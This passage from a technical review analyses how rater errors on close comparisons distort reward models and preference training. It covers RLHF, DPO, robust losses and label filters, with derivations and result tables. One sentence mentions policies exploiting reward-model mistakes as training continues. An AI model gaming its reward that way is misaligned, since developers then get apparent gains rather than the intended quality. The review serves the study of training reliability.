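A developer with repeated labels can bound the ceiling. Two randomly chosen raters agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at most max(p, 1 − p), so the ceiling is at least the agreement rate A. It is at most (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, for the same reason that the agreement formula understates the average error rate. If agreement is 60 per cent, the low end in the early RLHF projects, the ceiling is between 60 and 72 per cent. If agreement is 70 per cent, the ceiling is between 70 and 82 per cent.

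*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, estimates a ceiling on model accuracy from five raters per pair. On average, 74.1 per cent of the raters side with the majority, and the paper treats any accuracy above 78 per cent as suspect, probably a sign of leaked test data or misaligned labels. The warning is useful, but the majority share among so few raters tends to overestimate the ceiling. Five raters choosing at random would have an average majority share of 69 per cent, although nobody could predict their individual choices better than half the time.

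*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this problem for emotion labels by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, one to estimate the ceiling and the other to supply the labels for scoring. If a classifier clearly beats the ceiling, the paper's rule is to suspect an error in the estimate, leaked labels or a mismatched procedure rather than conclude that the classifier is superhuman. When the groups are small, the accuracy of one group's majority on the other group's labels underestimates the ceiling, because that majority is sometimes wrong. The true ceiling therefore tends to lie between this estimate and the simple majority share, which is usually too high.

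If most raters miss the same flaw, a reward model has to make the same mistake to get the highest possible accuracy on their labels. In the earlier example of the program with a hidden bug, 40 per cent of raters chose the correct program. A model that prefers the buggy program therefore scores 60 per cent on such labels, while one that matches the true reward scores 40 per cent.

### Picking the best of several samples

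Best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward, uses only the order of the rewards within a prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with the right order is optimal for this method, whatever the gaps between its rewards. A flexible network trained on unlimited, evenly paired comparisons learns the right order despite near-tie errors, so the errors don't harm best-of-n selection in that case.

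Rater errors can slightly reduce the quality of the responses that a linear reward model selects. In the previous section, a model trained on pairs that differed in one feature at a time had fitted weights of 0.314 and 1.734, compared with true weights of 0.5 and 2. Suppose the developer uses this model to choose among responses whose two features are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. However many responses there are to choose from, the chosen one achieves on average 99.8 per cent of the improvement in reward that the true weights would give. But the improvement in the minor feature is 27 per cent smaller than with the true weights, while the improvement in the major one is about 1 per cent larger. A test of overall quality would hardly detect the change, but users who care about the minor feature might notice it.

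### Policies trained with a penalty

In reinforcement learning, developers usually train the policy, the model that produces the responses, to maximise the average fitted reward minus λ times the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far. Under the optimal policy, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/λ). Training therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference between their rewards, so its size matters as well as its sign. DPO aims at the same policy without fitting a separate reward model.

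If errors halve every gap, halving λ restores the intended policy, but no λ can correct gaps that have shrunk by different proportions. Responses A, B and C from the earlier example, with true rewards of 2.5, 2 and 0, illustrate this. The example assumes that raters compare all three pairs equally often, that near-tie and uniform errors each flip 8.2 per cent of labels, and that the starting model gives each response the same probability. In the retuned rows, λ is set so that the odds between B and C are correct.

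| Rewards | λ | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 59 | 36 | 5 |
| Fitted under near-tie error | 1 | 55 | 39 | 6 |
| Fitted under near-tie error, retuned | 0.90 | 56 | 38 | 5 |
| Fitted under uniform error | 1 | 54 | 37 | 9 |
| Fitted under uniform error, retuned | 0.73 | 60 | 35 | 5 |

Without retuning, uniform error does more damage than near-tie error because it gives the worst response nearly twice its intended probability. Retuning corrects almost all of this, since uniform error shrinks the gaps in this example by similar proportions. Near-tie error gives A too little probability relative to B. Lowering λ to 0.69 would correct the odds between A and B but cut C's probability to 3 per cent. The damage is modest in either case. With λ at 1, the average true reward is 2.15 under near-tie error and 2.10 under uniform error, against 2.20 for the intended policy and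 1.5 for the starting model.

Developers normally use one λ for all prompts, but rater errors on close comparisons shrink reward gaps most on prompts whose responses are all close in quality. The trained policy then improves too little on those prompts relative to the others.

### Slow training when fitted rewards are close

Policies rarely reach the optimum of the penalised objective, so the speed of training matters too. Razin and colleagues relate it to the variance of the rewards that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. The variance is half the average squared gap in reward between two sampled responses, so if all the responses were near ties and rater errors shrank their gaps to 40 per cent, the variance would fall to 16 per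 cent and the lower limit on training time would rise by a factor of 1.8.

Razin and colleagues point out that developers commonly normalise rewards, which removes differences in overall scale. Normalising over the whole dataset would undo shrinkage common to all prompts, but not shrinkage concentrated on prompts with close responses.

In one paper's main experiment, researchers treated the scores of a public reward model as the truth and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters separately with each of six substitute reward models. Five were ordinary reward models that ranked 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's response pairs correctly. The sixth ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses scores that were closer together, with a variance of 0.11 after normalisation, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training with the sixth model raised the true reward significantly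 more slowly than training with less accurate models. Across the six, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberate inclusion of the sixth model.

The labels in this experiment contained no rater errors, so it shows only that compressed gaps can slow training even when the order is perfect. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner with an imperfect reward model and could decline as the policy exploited the model's mistakes.

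### Simulated raters and the policies they produce

Experiments with known errors have to simulate the raters. The B-Pref benchmark has four simulated teachers besides the Bradley–Terry teacher and the one with 10 per cent of its labels reversed. One is always right, one gives more weight to the end of each clip, one declines to compare two poor clips, and one marks clips with similar rewards as equal, which the loss counts as half a preference for each.

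On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found that the teachers who skipped queries or declared ties were more useful than the one who always gave the correct preference. This suggests that a forced choice between near-equal clips contributes little even when it is correct. Asking about uncertain pairs still led to higher returns than other ways of choosing queries, even though it drew more "equal" answers from the tie-declaring teacher.

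Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran such tests on language models in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and hold helpful dialogues. A larger reward model supplied the true preferences, which they corrupted by flipping labels uniformly at random, sampling choices from the Bradley–Terry model, or adding normally distributed errors to the rewards. They measured how often the trained model's response had a higher true reward than the starting model's.

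At error rates below 30 per cent, raising the error rate by 10 points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points, though training still helped at an error rate of 45 per cent. The three types of error did similar harm at equal rates. Increasing the Kullback–Leibler penalty did not help in general. Discarding pairs with small true gaps helped against the two types of error that depend on the gap, but not against uniform flips.

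This result doesn't settle how near-tie error compares with uniform error. DPO's loss already allows for the errors in Bradley–Terry choices, and normally distributed errors follow Thurstone's very similar curve, so neither kind adds extra flips. Gao and colleagues also count every choice of the lower-reward response as an error, so equal error rates in their study mean equal accuracy ceilings. Their win rate doesn't measure the size of each improvement, which makes it a poor test of distorted reward gaps.

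A more recent experiment on language models likewise adds no flips beyond those the Bradley–Terry model produces. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the best achievable true reward grows with the number of comparisons, M. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward for 300,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then applied best-of-n selection with up to 8,192 samples, and separately reweighted the samples to approximate the penalised policy.

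Replacing error-free labels with Bradley–Terry choices changed 33.6 per cent of them, so even the true reward would match only about 66 per cent of the noisy labels. The gain in true reward still grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the amount of data. For the smallest reward model with best-of-n selection, this curve explained 95 per cent of the variation with noisy labels and 99 per cent without. With noisy labels, plain log M fitted equally well. The size of the gain at a given M may still differ between noisy and error-free labels.

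Aouad and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, the same growth rate is possible with Bradley–Terry noise. In the proof, they compare every pair of responses in a set once and rank the responses by the share of comparisons they win. Near-tie flips don't change the order of the expected win shares in this design, so a similar result probably holds with such flips, at least for methods that use only the ranking.

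### Experiments that aim errors at close pairs

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to directly comparing near-tie and uniform errors. They start with a simulated rater's correct preferences and reverse 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the labels. Some types of error affect pairs of clips with similar movements, with similarity measured directly or through a neural encoder. Another type depends on differences in the magnitude of the robot's actions. "Margin" errors affect pairs with similar predicted rewards, and hybrid types combine this criterion with the others. Adversarial errors affect the labels that the learning algorithm is least likely to recognise as wrong.

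The main experiments used RIME, an algorithm that filters out or reverses suspicious labels. Li and colleagues also tested three algorithms without such a filter, including PEBBLE. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final return (the total true reward in an episode) over five runs.

| Task and error rate | RIME, uniform | RIME, margin | PEBBLE, uniform | PEBBLE, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
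| Walker, 10% | 848 ± 99 | 918 ± 65 | 864 ± 87 | 794 ± 186 |
| Walker, 20% | 633 ± 153 | 674 ± 214 | 563 ± 208 | 628 ± 307 |
| Walker, 30% | 363 ± 177 | 498 ± 130 | 535 ± 281 | 280 ± 189 |
| Walker, 40% | 120 ± 104 | 113 ± 125 | 127 ± 66 | 226 ± 195 |
| HalfCheetah, 10% | 652 ± 84 | 550 ± 222 | 635 ± 55 | 673 ± 58 |
| HalfCheetah, 20% | 555 ± 79 | 455 ± 136 | 584 ± 74 | 488 ± 238 |
| HalfCheetah, 30% | 473 ± 83 | 182 ± 114 | 466 ± 77 | 322 ± 200 |
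| HalfCheetah, 40% | 309 ± 102 | 2 ± 5 | 234 ± 145 | 188 ± 158 |
| Quadruped, 10% | 575 ± 270 | 460 ± 240 | 268 ± 93 | 297 ± 108 |
| Quadruped, 20% | 328 ± 168 | 340 ± 181 | 175 ± 31 | 206 ± 98 |
| Quadruped, 30% | 313 ± 194 | 195 ± 118 | 130 ± 78 | 146 ± 74 |
| Quadruped, 40% | 102 ± 25 | 120 ± 93 | 98 ± 42 | 87 ± 86 |

The drop in return on HalfCheetah at 40 per cent, from 309 to 2, is far too large to be chance. Chance could easily explain Walker's higher return under margin errors at 30 per cent, 498 against 363, given only five runs.

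RIME's filter appears to explain much of the extra harm from margin errors. With three further robot-arm tasks included, RIME had a lower average return under margin errors than under uniform errors in 19 of 24 combinations of task and error rate. The three algorithms without a filter did worse under margin errors in only 34 of 72 combinations, about as many as expected if the type of error made no difference. On HalfCheetah at a 40 per cent error rate, PEBBLE's average fell only from 234 to 188, a small difference given the spread. The filter looks for labels that conflict with the model's confident predictions, so it has little basis for detecting errors when the model predicts that a pair is close.

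These margin errors are also harsher than near-tie error as defined here. Li and colleagues reverse every label whose predicted gap falls below a threshold and leave the rest unchanged. This teaches the model the wrong order for close pairs, whereas near-tie error makes their labels less informative. Closeness in the experiment also depends on the model's predictions. Two clips with very different true rewards count as close until the model learns to tell them apart, which the reversed labels can prevent.

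Errors on clips with similar movements often did less harm than uniform errors. With RIME on Walker at a 40 per cent error rate, the average return was 360 when errors fell on similar clips, with similarity measured by direct distance, and 120 when errors were uniform. Li and colleagues suggest that confusing similar clips does little harm because they earn similar rewards. On Quadruped, however, the same errors gave lower average returns than uniform errors at all four error rates.

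Vision-language models of three sizes also served as raters, comparing pairs of images from two tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the smallest model was wrong on 45.8 per cent of pairs, mostly those with similar images. An agent trained on its ratings still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 under uniform errors at the same rate. One would expect this if the rater got the easy comparisons right.

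The other results do not show a consistent advantage over uniform errors. The two larger raters were wrong on 7.0 and 0.8 per cent of CartPole pairs, and agents trained on their labels had returns of −158 and −46, worse than the −22 and −23 with uniform errors at the same rates. In a robot soccer task, training on the vision-language rater's labels gave better results than training with uniform errors for one of the three model sizes, but no agent solved the task. The larger models had only one run each.

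### Near-tie and uniform errors at the same rate

The theory shows more clearly than these experiments when near-tie errors matter. They do less harm when the main task is to avoid responses that are much worse than the alternatives. Suppose one response is better by a gap of 8 and the starting model gives both the same probability. With λ at 1, the intended policy produces the worse response about once for every 3,000 times it produces the better one. If raters flip 8.5 per cent of labels at every gap and compare the two directly, the fitted gap is only 2.4, and the policy produces the worse response about once for every 11 times it produces the better one. With the near-tie errors in the working example, the figure is about once for every 2,300.

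Near-tie errors do more harm when the developer has to choose among responses that are all good. In the working example, errors at very small gaps reduce the majority for the better response to 40 per cent of its normal size, so identifying that response takes about six times as many labels. A uniform error rate of 8.5 per cent requires only about 1.4 times as many. Near-tie errors also reduce the relative weight of a minor quality that raters see mainly in close pairs, and changing λ does not restore it.

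*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, 2022) finds that classifiers often tolerate uniform label errors, but that accuracy can fall even at low error rates if the errors concentrate where they can move the decision boundary. For a pair of responses, this boundary lies where the gap between them is zero. Given enough data, flipped labels don't move the boundary if flips are equally likely in both directions and their probability stays below one half. If raters favour longer responses on close pairs, or get most close pairs wrong as in the margin experiment, the boundary moves and even the reward model's ranking of the responses becomes unreliable.

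## Losses and filters that assume one error rate

The standard corrections for rater errors assume every comparison has the same flip probability. Some include the rate in the loss, others use a loss whose best fit does not depend on the rate, and others drop labels that look wrong. Below, c is the constant rate the developer assumes and e is the true rate.

### Allowing for random answers

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. They assumed that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, reasoning that people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward. A random answer agrees with the rater's preference half the time, so this assumption implies a flip rate c of 5 per cent.

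Let g be the predicted gap in favour of the response that the rater chose, and σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)) the logistic curve. The loss for the record becomes

−log[c + (1 − 2c)·σ(g)].

If e equals c on every comparison, this model is correct, and unlimited labels give the true gaps. The loss also cannot exceed −log c, which is 3.0 when c is 5 per cent, so a label that contradicts a wide predicted gap has little influence. On near ties, where g is close to zero, the correction multiplies the influence of right and wrong labels by the same factor, 1 − 2c, so it does not reduce the influence of wrong labels relative to right ones.

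### Label smoothing and the unbiased loss

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every label as slightly uncertain. If L(g) = log[1 + exp(−g)] is the ordinary loss, the cDPO loss is

(1 − c)·L(g) + c·L(−g) = L(g) + c·g.

The shorter form holds because L(−g) = L(g) + g. The extra term pulls the gap towards zero with constant strength. Researchers who work on classifiers call this label smoothing and use it to reduce overfitting. With c at 10 per cent, the loss for a single label is lowest at a gap of 2.20, and widening the gap further raises the loss.

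Label smoothing adds to the effect of flipped labels instead of correcting it. If a share p of the labels favour the first response, cDPO fits a share of c + (1 − 2c)p, where c is the assumed error rate. Flips change the true share into the recorded share by the same formula, so cDPO shrinks gaps that the flips have already shrunk.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term and rescale the result:

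[(1 − c)·L(g) − c·L(−g)] / (1 − 2c) = L(g) − c·g/(1 − 2c).

This method is called rDPO. If the assumed rate is right, its loss, averaged over the random flips, provably equals the ordinary loss on unflipped labels. The same loss works for a separate reward model. The bound proved for rDPO implies that it needs about 1/(1 − 2c)² times as many labels as DPO needs without flips, where c is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a rate of 10 per cent and 25 times as many at 40 per cent.

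The unbiased loss has another problem when each pair has only one label, as in most reward-model datasets. A network flexible enough to fit every label could lower this loss without limit by widening every gap, including those with wrong labels. The ordinary loss also favours wider gaps, but its push fades as the gap grows, while rDPO adds a constant push of c/(1 − 2c) that never fades. At an error rate of 40 per cent this constant is 2, twice the strongest push the ordinary loss can give. All labels then have similar influence whatever the model predicts, and the fitted gaps depend heavily on when training stops.

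### A constant rate applied to near-tie errors

Suppose the true errors are the near-tie errors of the working example, e = 0.3·exp(−|d|), and the developer corrects them with a constant c. Both the constant-rate likelihood and rDPO then aim for the corrected share (p − c)/(1 − 2c). In terms of the true preference s, this equals

1/2 + [(1 − 2e)/(1 − 2c)]·(s − 1/2).

The correction is exact where e equals c. The fitted gap stays too small where e is larger than c and becomes too large where e is smaller. The table gives the fitted gap for a single pair with unlimited labels.

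| True gap | Flip rate (%) | No correction | cDPO, c = 10% | Constant rate, c = 5% | Constant rate, c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.2 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1.73 | 1.27 | 2.08 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.01 | no finite value | no finite value |

With the assumed flip rate c at 10 per cent, the corrected estimate is still a fifth too small for a true gap of 0.5 and is a third too large for a true gap of 2. At a true gap of 4, raters choose the better response 97.7 per cent of the time, but a constant flip rate of 10 per cent allows at most 90 per cent. The corrected probability is therefore 110 per cent, which no finite gap can fit. It exceeds 100 per cent for every true gap above 2.46. Even with c at 2 per cent, the correction turns a gap of 4 into 5.67 and raises the estimate for a gap of 0.5 only from 0.31 to 0.33.

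In a full dataset the gaps must add up, which keeps the estimates finite but spreads errors from one pair to others. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have true gaps of 0.5 and 2. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the uncorrected fit gives gaps of 0.35 and 1.80, so the second is 5.2 times the first instead of 4 times. The rDPO loss with c at 10 per cent gives 0.51 and 3.28, a ratio of 6.5, and the constant-rate likelihood gives 0.43 and 3.17, a ratio of 7.4. Both corrections bring the small gap closer to its true value, but they distort the ratio more than the uncorrected fit does.

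A constant correction can still be useful if its rate, c, is no higher than the flip rate on the easiest comparisons, because the formula shows that it then never overshoots. Suppose the flip rate is 30 per cent at a tie and levels off at 2 per cent as the gap grows, so that e = 0.02 + 0.28·exp(−|d|). Setting c to 2 per cent raises the fitted value for a gap of 4 from 3.12 to 3.74, but for a gap of 0.5 only from 0.31 to 0.32. Christiano and colleagues justified their allowance on the grounds that some errors remain on very unequal pairs. That reasoning supports a correction this low, but not one set to the dataset's average error rate, which near ties inflate.

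### Losses that preserve only the order

Another family of losses needs no estimate of the rate. A loss S is symmetric if S(g) + S(−g) equals the same constant K for every gap. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(g)), is an example, and so is the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the gap rises from −1 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. With flip probability e, the average loss on a pair is

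(1 − e)·S(g) + e·S(−g) = (1 − 2e)·S(g) + e·K.

When L(g) + L(−g) is constant, the flips multiply the loss by a positive number and add a constant, so the same gap still gives the lowest value. This doesn't hold for the logistic loss, because its L(g) + L(−g) grows as the gap widens in either direction.

The argument doesn't require a constant error rate. Menon and colleagues prove that for symmetric losses, the loss on clean labels equals a weighted loss on the recorded ones, with weight 1/(1 − 2e) for each case, plus a term that does not depend on the classifier. If the classifier's output can be set separately for each case, the weights don't affect which output is best. The best classifier for the recorded labels is then also the best for the clean ones, even if e varies from case to case, provided it stays below one half. In the working example e never exceeds 0.3, so by their bound a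 classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most 2.5 times its excess error on recorded labels.

Menon and colleagues show that, with enough data and a rich enough classifier, any method that learns to classify the recorded labels optimally, including minimizing the logistic loss, also gets the order right. But the gaps between a reward model's scores must add up across pairs, which is why a Bradley–Terry fit to uneven comparisons could reverse two responses in the earlier examples. Symmetric losses avoid this if every pair of responses has some chance of being compared. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under this condition, the best-fitting rewards put all responses in the true order. The proof assumes a constant error rate, but Menon and colleagues' weighting argument extends it to near-tie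 errors.

The guarantee is weaker for a small model that can't rank every pair correctly, because the weights then affect which pairs it gets wrong. Suppose a model can correctly order either four pairs with a gap of 0.5 or one pair with a gap of 2, but not both. When predicted gaps are wide, getting a pair wrong raises the sigmoid loss by 2p − 1, where p is the recorded share for the better response. Without flips, getting the four close pairs wrong adds 0.98 in total and getting the wide pair wrong adds 0.76, so the model minimizes its loss by ranking the close pairs correctly. Near-tie errors lower these amounts to 0.62 and 0.70, so the model now minimizes its loss by ranking the wide pair correctly instead. Menon and colleagues note that their result may fail for a restricted class of functions.

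Symmetric losses also fail to recover the size of the reward gap, g. On a pair where a share p of the recorded labels favour the better response, the average sigmoid loss is p − (2p − 1)·σ(g), which keeps falling as g grows, whether p is 51 or 99 per cent. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *ROPO* that the best-fitting preference probability is therefore 0 or 1. The ramp loss stops falling at a gap of 1, but it does so for near ties and easy pairs alike.

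A developer also cannot recover the strength of raters' preferences afterwards without knowing the error rates. Menon and colleagues show that only the 50 per cent threshold stays the same whatever the flip rate. To test whether raters truly prefer a response with a probability above 75 per cent, a developer has to check whether the recorded share is above 75 per cent minus half the flip rate. That threshold is 70 per cent if the flip rate is 10 per cent, and 60 per cent if it is 30 per cent.

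Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the rewards, so a symmetric loss suits it. For policies trained with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, Nishimori and colleagues prove that rewards in the right order always produce a policy with a higher average true reward than the starting model. This guarantee is weak because it doesn't show how close the policy comes to the best one. If training widens every gap between rewards without limit, the policy puts nearly all its probability on one response per prompt, and the penalty no longer controls how far the policy drifts from the starting model.

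Nishimori and colleagues extend their result to raters whose error rate depends on whether the first or the second response is better. Because the order on the page is arbitrary, they replace the two rates with their average. This works for a rater who favours one position, provided the placement is random. It doesn't cover their own example of a rater who prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3's regardless of quality, because those errors depend on which model wrote the response, and shuffling the order doesn't remove them.

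### Why a high loss seldom identifies an error on a close pair

Filters rely on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so a label with a high loss partway through training is more likely to be wrong. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) sets two thresholds on the loss. It drops labels whose loss falls between them and reverses labels whose loss is above the upper one.

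They derive the lower threshold from the losses of correct labels. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives each one a probability of at least exp(−ρ), so a wrong label must have a loss of at least −log[1 − exp(−ρ)]. This bound is 2.35 when ρ is 0.1, which puts the two groups far apart, but only 0.93 when ρ is 0.5. On an exact tie, even the best model gives either label a loss of 0.69, and when ρ is 0.69 the bound for wrong labels is also 0.69.

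A label for the worse response has a higher loss than a label for the better one, and the difference equals the predicted gap. The next table shows both losses for a model that has learned the true gaps, along with the share of labels for the worse response that are flips under near-tie error and under a uniform error of 10 per cent.

| True gap | Loss, label for better response | Loss, label for worse response | Flips among the latter, near-tie error (%) | Flips among the latter, uniform error (%) |
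|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 27 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 25 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 24 | 45 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 23 | 86 |

A filter that removes the highest losses first removes labels that favour the worse response on pairs with large reward gaps. If the error rate is uniform, 86 per cent of these labels at a gap of 4 are rater errors, so the filter mostly removes mistakes. If errors are concentrated on near-ties, 77 per cent are genuine choices under the Bradley–Terry model, and their frequency is what shows that the gap is 4 and not 6. Removing them makes the raters look unanimous, which pushes the fitted gap towards infinity. The filter reaches the close pairs last, although most of the errors are there. Like a constant correction, it therefore widens large gaps too much and leaves small ones mostly uncorrected.

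ROPO combines a filter with a partly symmetric loss. Liang and colleagues add the sigmoid loss to the DPO loss, giving the sigmoid loss 14 times the weight. They train for a while, drop the 20 per cent of records with the highest loss, and repeat. For each dropped prompt they generate new responses, pair them with the original ones, which they always label as better, and add the pair with the lowest loss to the training data. If a filter with access to the true rewards dropped 20 per cent of the labels from an equal mix of the four gaps in the table, it would remove about three genuine choices for every near-tie flip.

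Liang and colleagues prove that the DPO loss separates right labels from wrong ones only if the model's predictions are already close to their final values, and that the required accuracy rises as the true preference approaches 50 per cent. With a flip rate of 30 per cent and a true preference of 60 per cent, the predictions must be within 4 percentage points of those values. For the sigmoid loss, they need only be within 50 points of the all-or-nothing optimum. In effect, the model must already rank the pair correctly, which is hard on a near tie.

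In an experiment on summaries with artificially flipped labels, 60 per cent of the records that ROPO would drop were flipped, compared with 34 per cent for DPO. Both losses fall steadily as the predicted gap rises, so for any one model they would rank the records identically. ROPO's improvement must therefore come from the model trained with its loss, not from a better criterion for spotting errors.

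Pan and colleagues look for labels that conflict with those of similar responses. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of points with the least total mismatch. One set is the responses with their recorded labels, and the other is the same responses with the model's predictions. The mismatch is small if the two texts have similar embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning) and the label agrees with the prediction. The method matches only a fixed share of the data and leaves the labels with the largest mismatch out of training. The best share was about one minus the flip rate, so the developer still needs a rough estimate of that rate.

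SelectiveRM scores single responses, so its tests contain no near ties between two responses. Pan and colleagues say that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent with the meaning of the text than wrong ones. If a developer adapted it to comparisons, it would probably have the same problem as RIME and ROPO, because similar close pairs have almost evenly split labels and neither label stands out.

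*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin et al., 2024) develops a stricter version of the outlier idea. It proves that its method learns the true reward and finds the wrong labels if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A few careless batches could meet that condition, but the number of near-tie errors grows in proportion to the dataset as long as raters keep seeing close pairs, so the proof doesn't cover them.

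### How the methods compare, and on which errors

The best result for rDPO comes from Chowdhury and colleagues' own experiment on film reviews. They generated reviews with a small language model, GPT-2 Large, scored them for positive sentiment with a separate classifier, and flipped 40 per cent of the preference labels. After 1,000 training steps on the flipped data, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained without flipped labels also reached 0.99. To get a clean starting dataset, they had kept only pairs with a reward gap above 0.1, which removed the closest comparisons.

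Later comparisons on language models have been less favourable to rDPO. Liang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets, giving six combinations, and GPT-4 judged the results against reference answers. With no added flips, rDPO had a lower win rate than DPO in all six. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, it had a higher win rate in three, and with 40 per cent, in all six. This resembles Hug's finding for survey data that a correction helps only at higher error rates.

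ROPO had the highest win rate in every combination, and it led DPO on summaries by at least 16 points even with no added flips. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels contain many errors. Their results for Mistral-7B on the UltraFeedback dataset suggest that the lead may also come from ROPO's newly generated responses. With no added flips, DPO scored 90.6 per cent, the new loss alone 89.2, and the loss plus the filter 89.4. ROPO passed DPO only when the newly generated responses were added, reaching 91.1. Liang and colleagues also call the filter the most effective component, but with 40 per cent of labels flipped, the loss added 3.7 points and the filter 1.7.

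Nishimori and colleagues tested the losses without filters or new responses, which makes the comparison easier to interpret. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, flipped labels uniformly, and gave rDPO the true flip rate. The table shows win rates against reference answers, judged by GPT-4o-mini and averaged over ten samplings of the responses.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips (%) | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped (%) | UltraFeedback, no added flips (%) | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped (%) |
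|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO (loss only) | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

rDPO did no better than DPO despite being given the exact flip rate. Uniform flips leave the order intact, so correcting the size of the gaps may not change the win rate much. The unbiased loss is also unstable with one label per pair, as described earlier. The sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 and 5.2 points at the highest flip rate, and by 1.3 and 3.0 points with no added flips. The results without added flips are the closest this study comes to a test on real rater errors, including those on near ties. They slightly favour the sigmoid loss but don't show whether errors on close pairs are the reason.

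A simpler experiment in the same paper suggests that symmetric losses help mainly by limiting memorisation. Nishimori and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the digit was the reward and the labels followed Bradley–Terry. When they flipped 40 per cent of the labels, accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8 to 58.3 per cent with the logistic loss and from 92.2 to 70.8 per cent with the symmetric ramp loss. With unlimited data, uniform flips should leave the order correct under either loss. But the networks went through the same 10,000 pairs 100 times, so they probably memorised many of the flipped labels.

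In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made label errors depend on content. They gave each pair a flip probability based on features such as response length and the model's reward margin, and reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. With 10 per cent of UltraFeedback labels reversed, a small language model trained with DPO ranked 61.8 per cent of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.9 per cent for rDPO and 64.9 per cent for ROPO. With 40 per cent reversed, all three methods were close to chance, at 51.9 per cent for DPO, 47.7 for rDPO and 54.1 for ROPO. Their own method, which estimates a separate error rate for each pair, did much better.

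The poor results at 40 per cent are unsurprising because every pair that met the criterion had its label reversed. The flip rate on those pairs was therefore 1, and any method that assumes a rate below one half will learn the reversed preference. The design also leaves out most near ties. Before flipping any labels, Xu and colleagues removed the UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which reduced the training set from 61,100 to 42,400 pairs. Their other dataset has unusually large differences between the chosen and rejected responses.

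Pan and colleagues compared SelectiveRM with 15 other methods for noisy labels on ratings of single responses. SelectiveRM had the lowest mean squared error on all three datasets, but its lead over the best competitor was small: 0.063 against 0.066 on HelpSteer, 0.107 against 0.108 on UltraFeedback and 0.057 against 0.062 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Ordinary training gave errors of 0.083, 0.120 and 0.089. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from leaving labels out, since a version that did this but ignored text similarity reached 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062.

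| Study | Methods compared | Which labels it flipped | Treatment of close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues, film reviews | DPO, cDPO, rDPO and two other losses | 40%, uniformly | Removed before flipping |
| Liang and colleagues | DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO, ROPO | 20 or 40%, uniformly | Same flip rate as other pairs |
| Nishimori and colleagues | DPO, cDPO, rDPO, ROPO's loss, ramp, sigmoid | Up to 40%, uniformly | Same flip rate as other pairs |
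| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | DPO, SimPO, cDPO, rDPO, ROPO and their own method | 10 to 40%, by content | Removed before flipping |
| Pan and colleagues | SelectiveRM and 15 others | Labels on single responses | No pairs in the data |
| Li and colleagues | RIME and three algorithms without a filter | 10 to 40%, several patterns | One pattern flips all the closest pairs |

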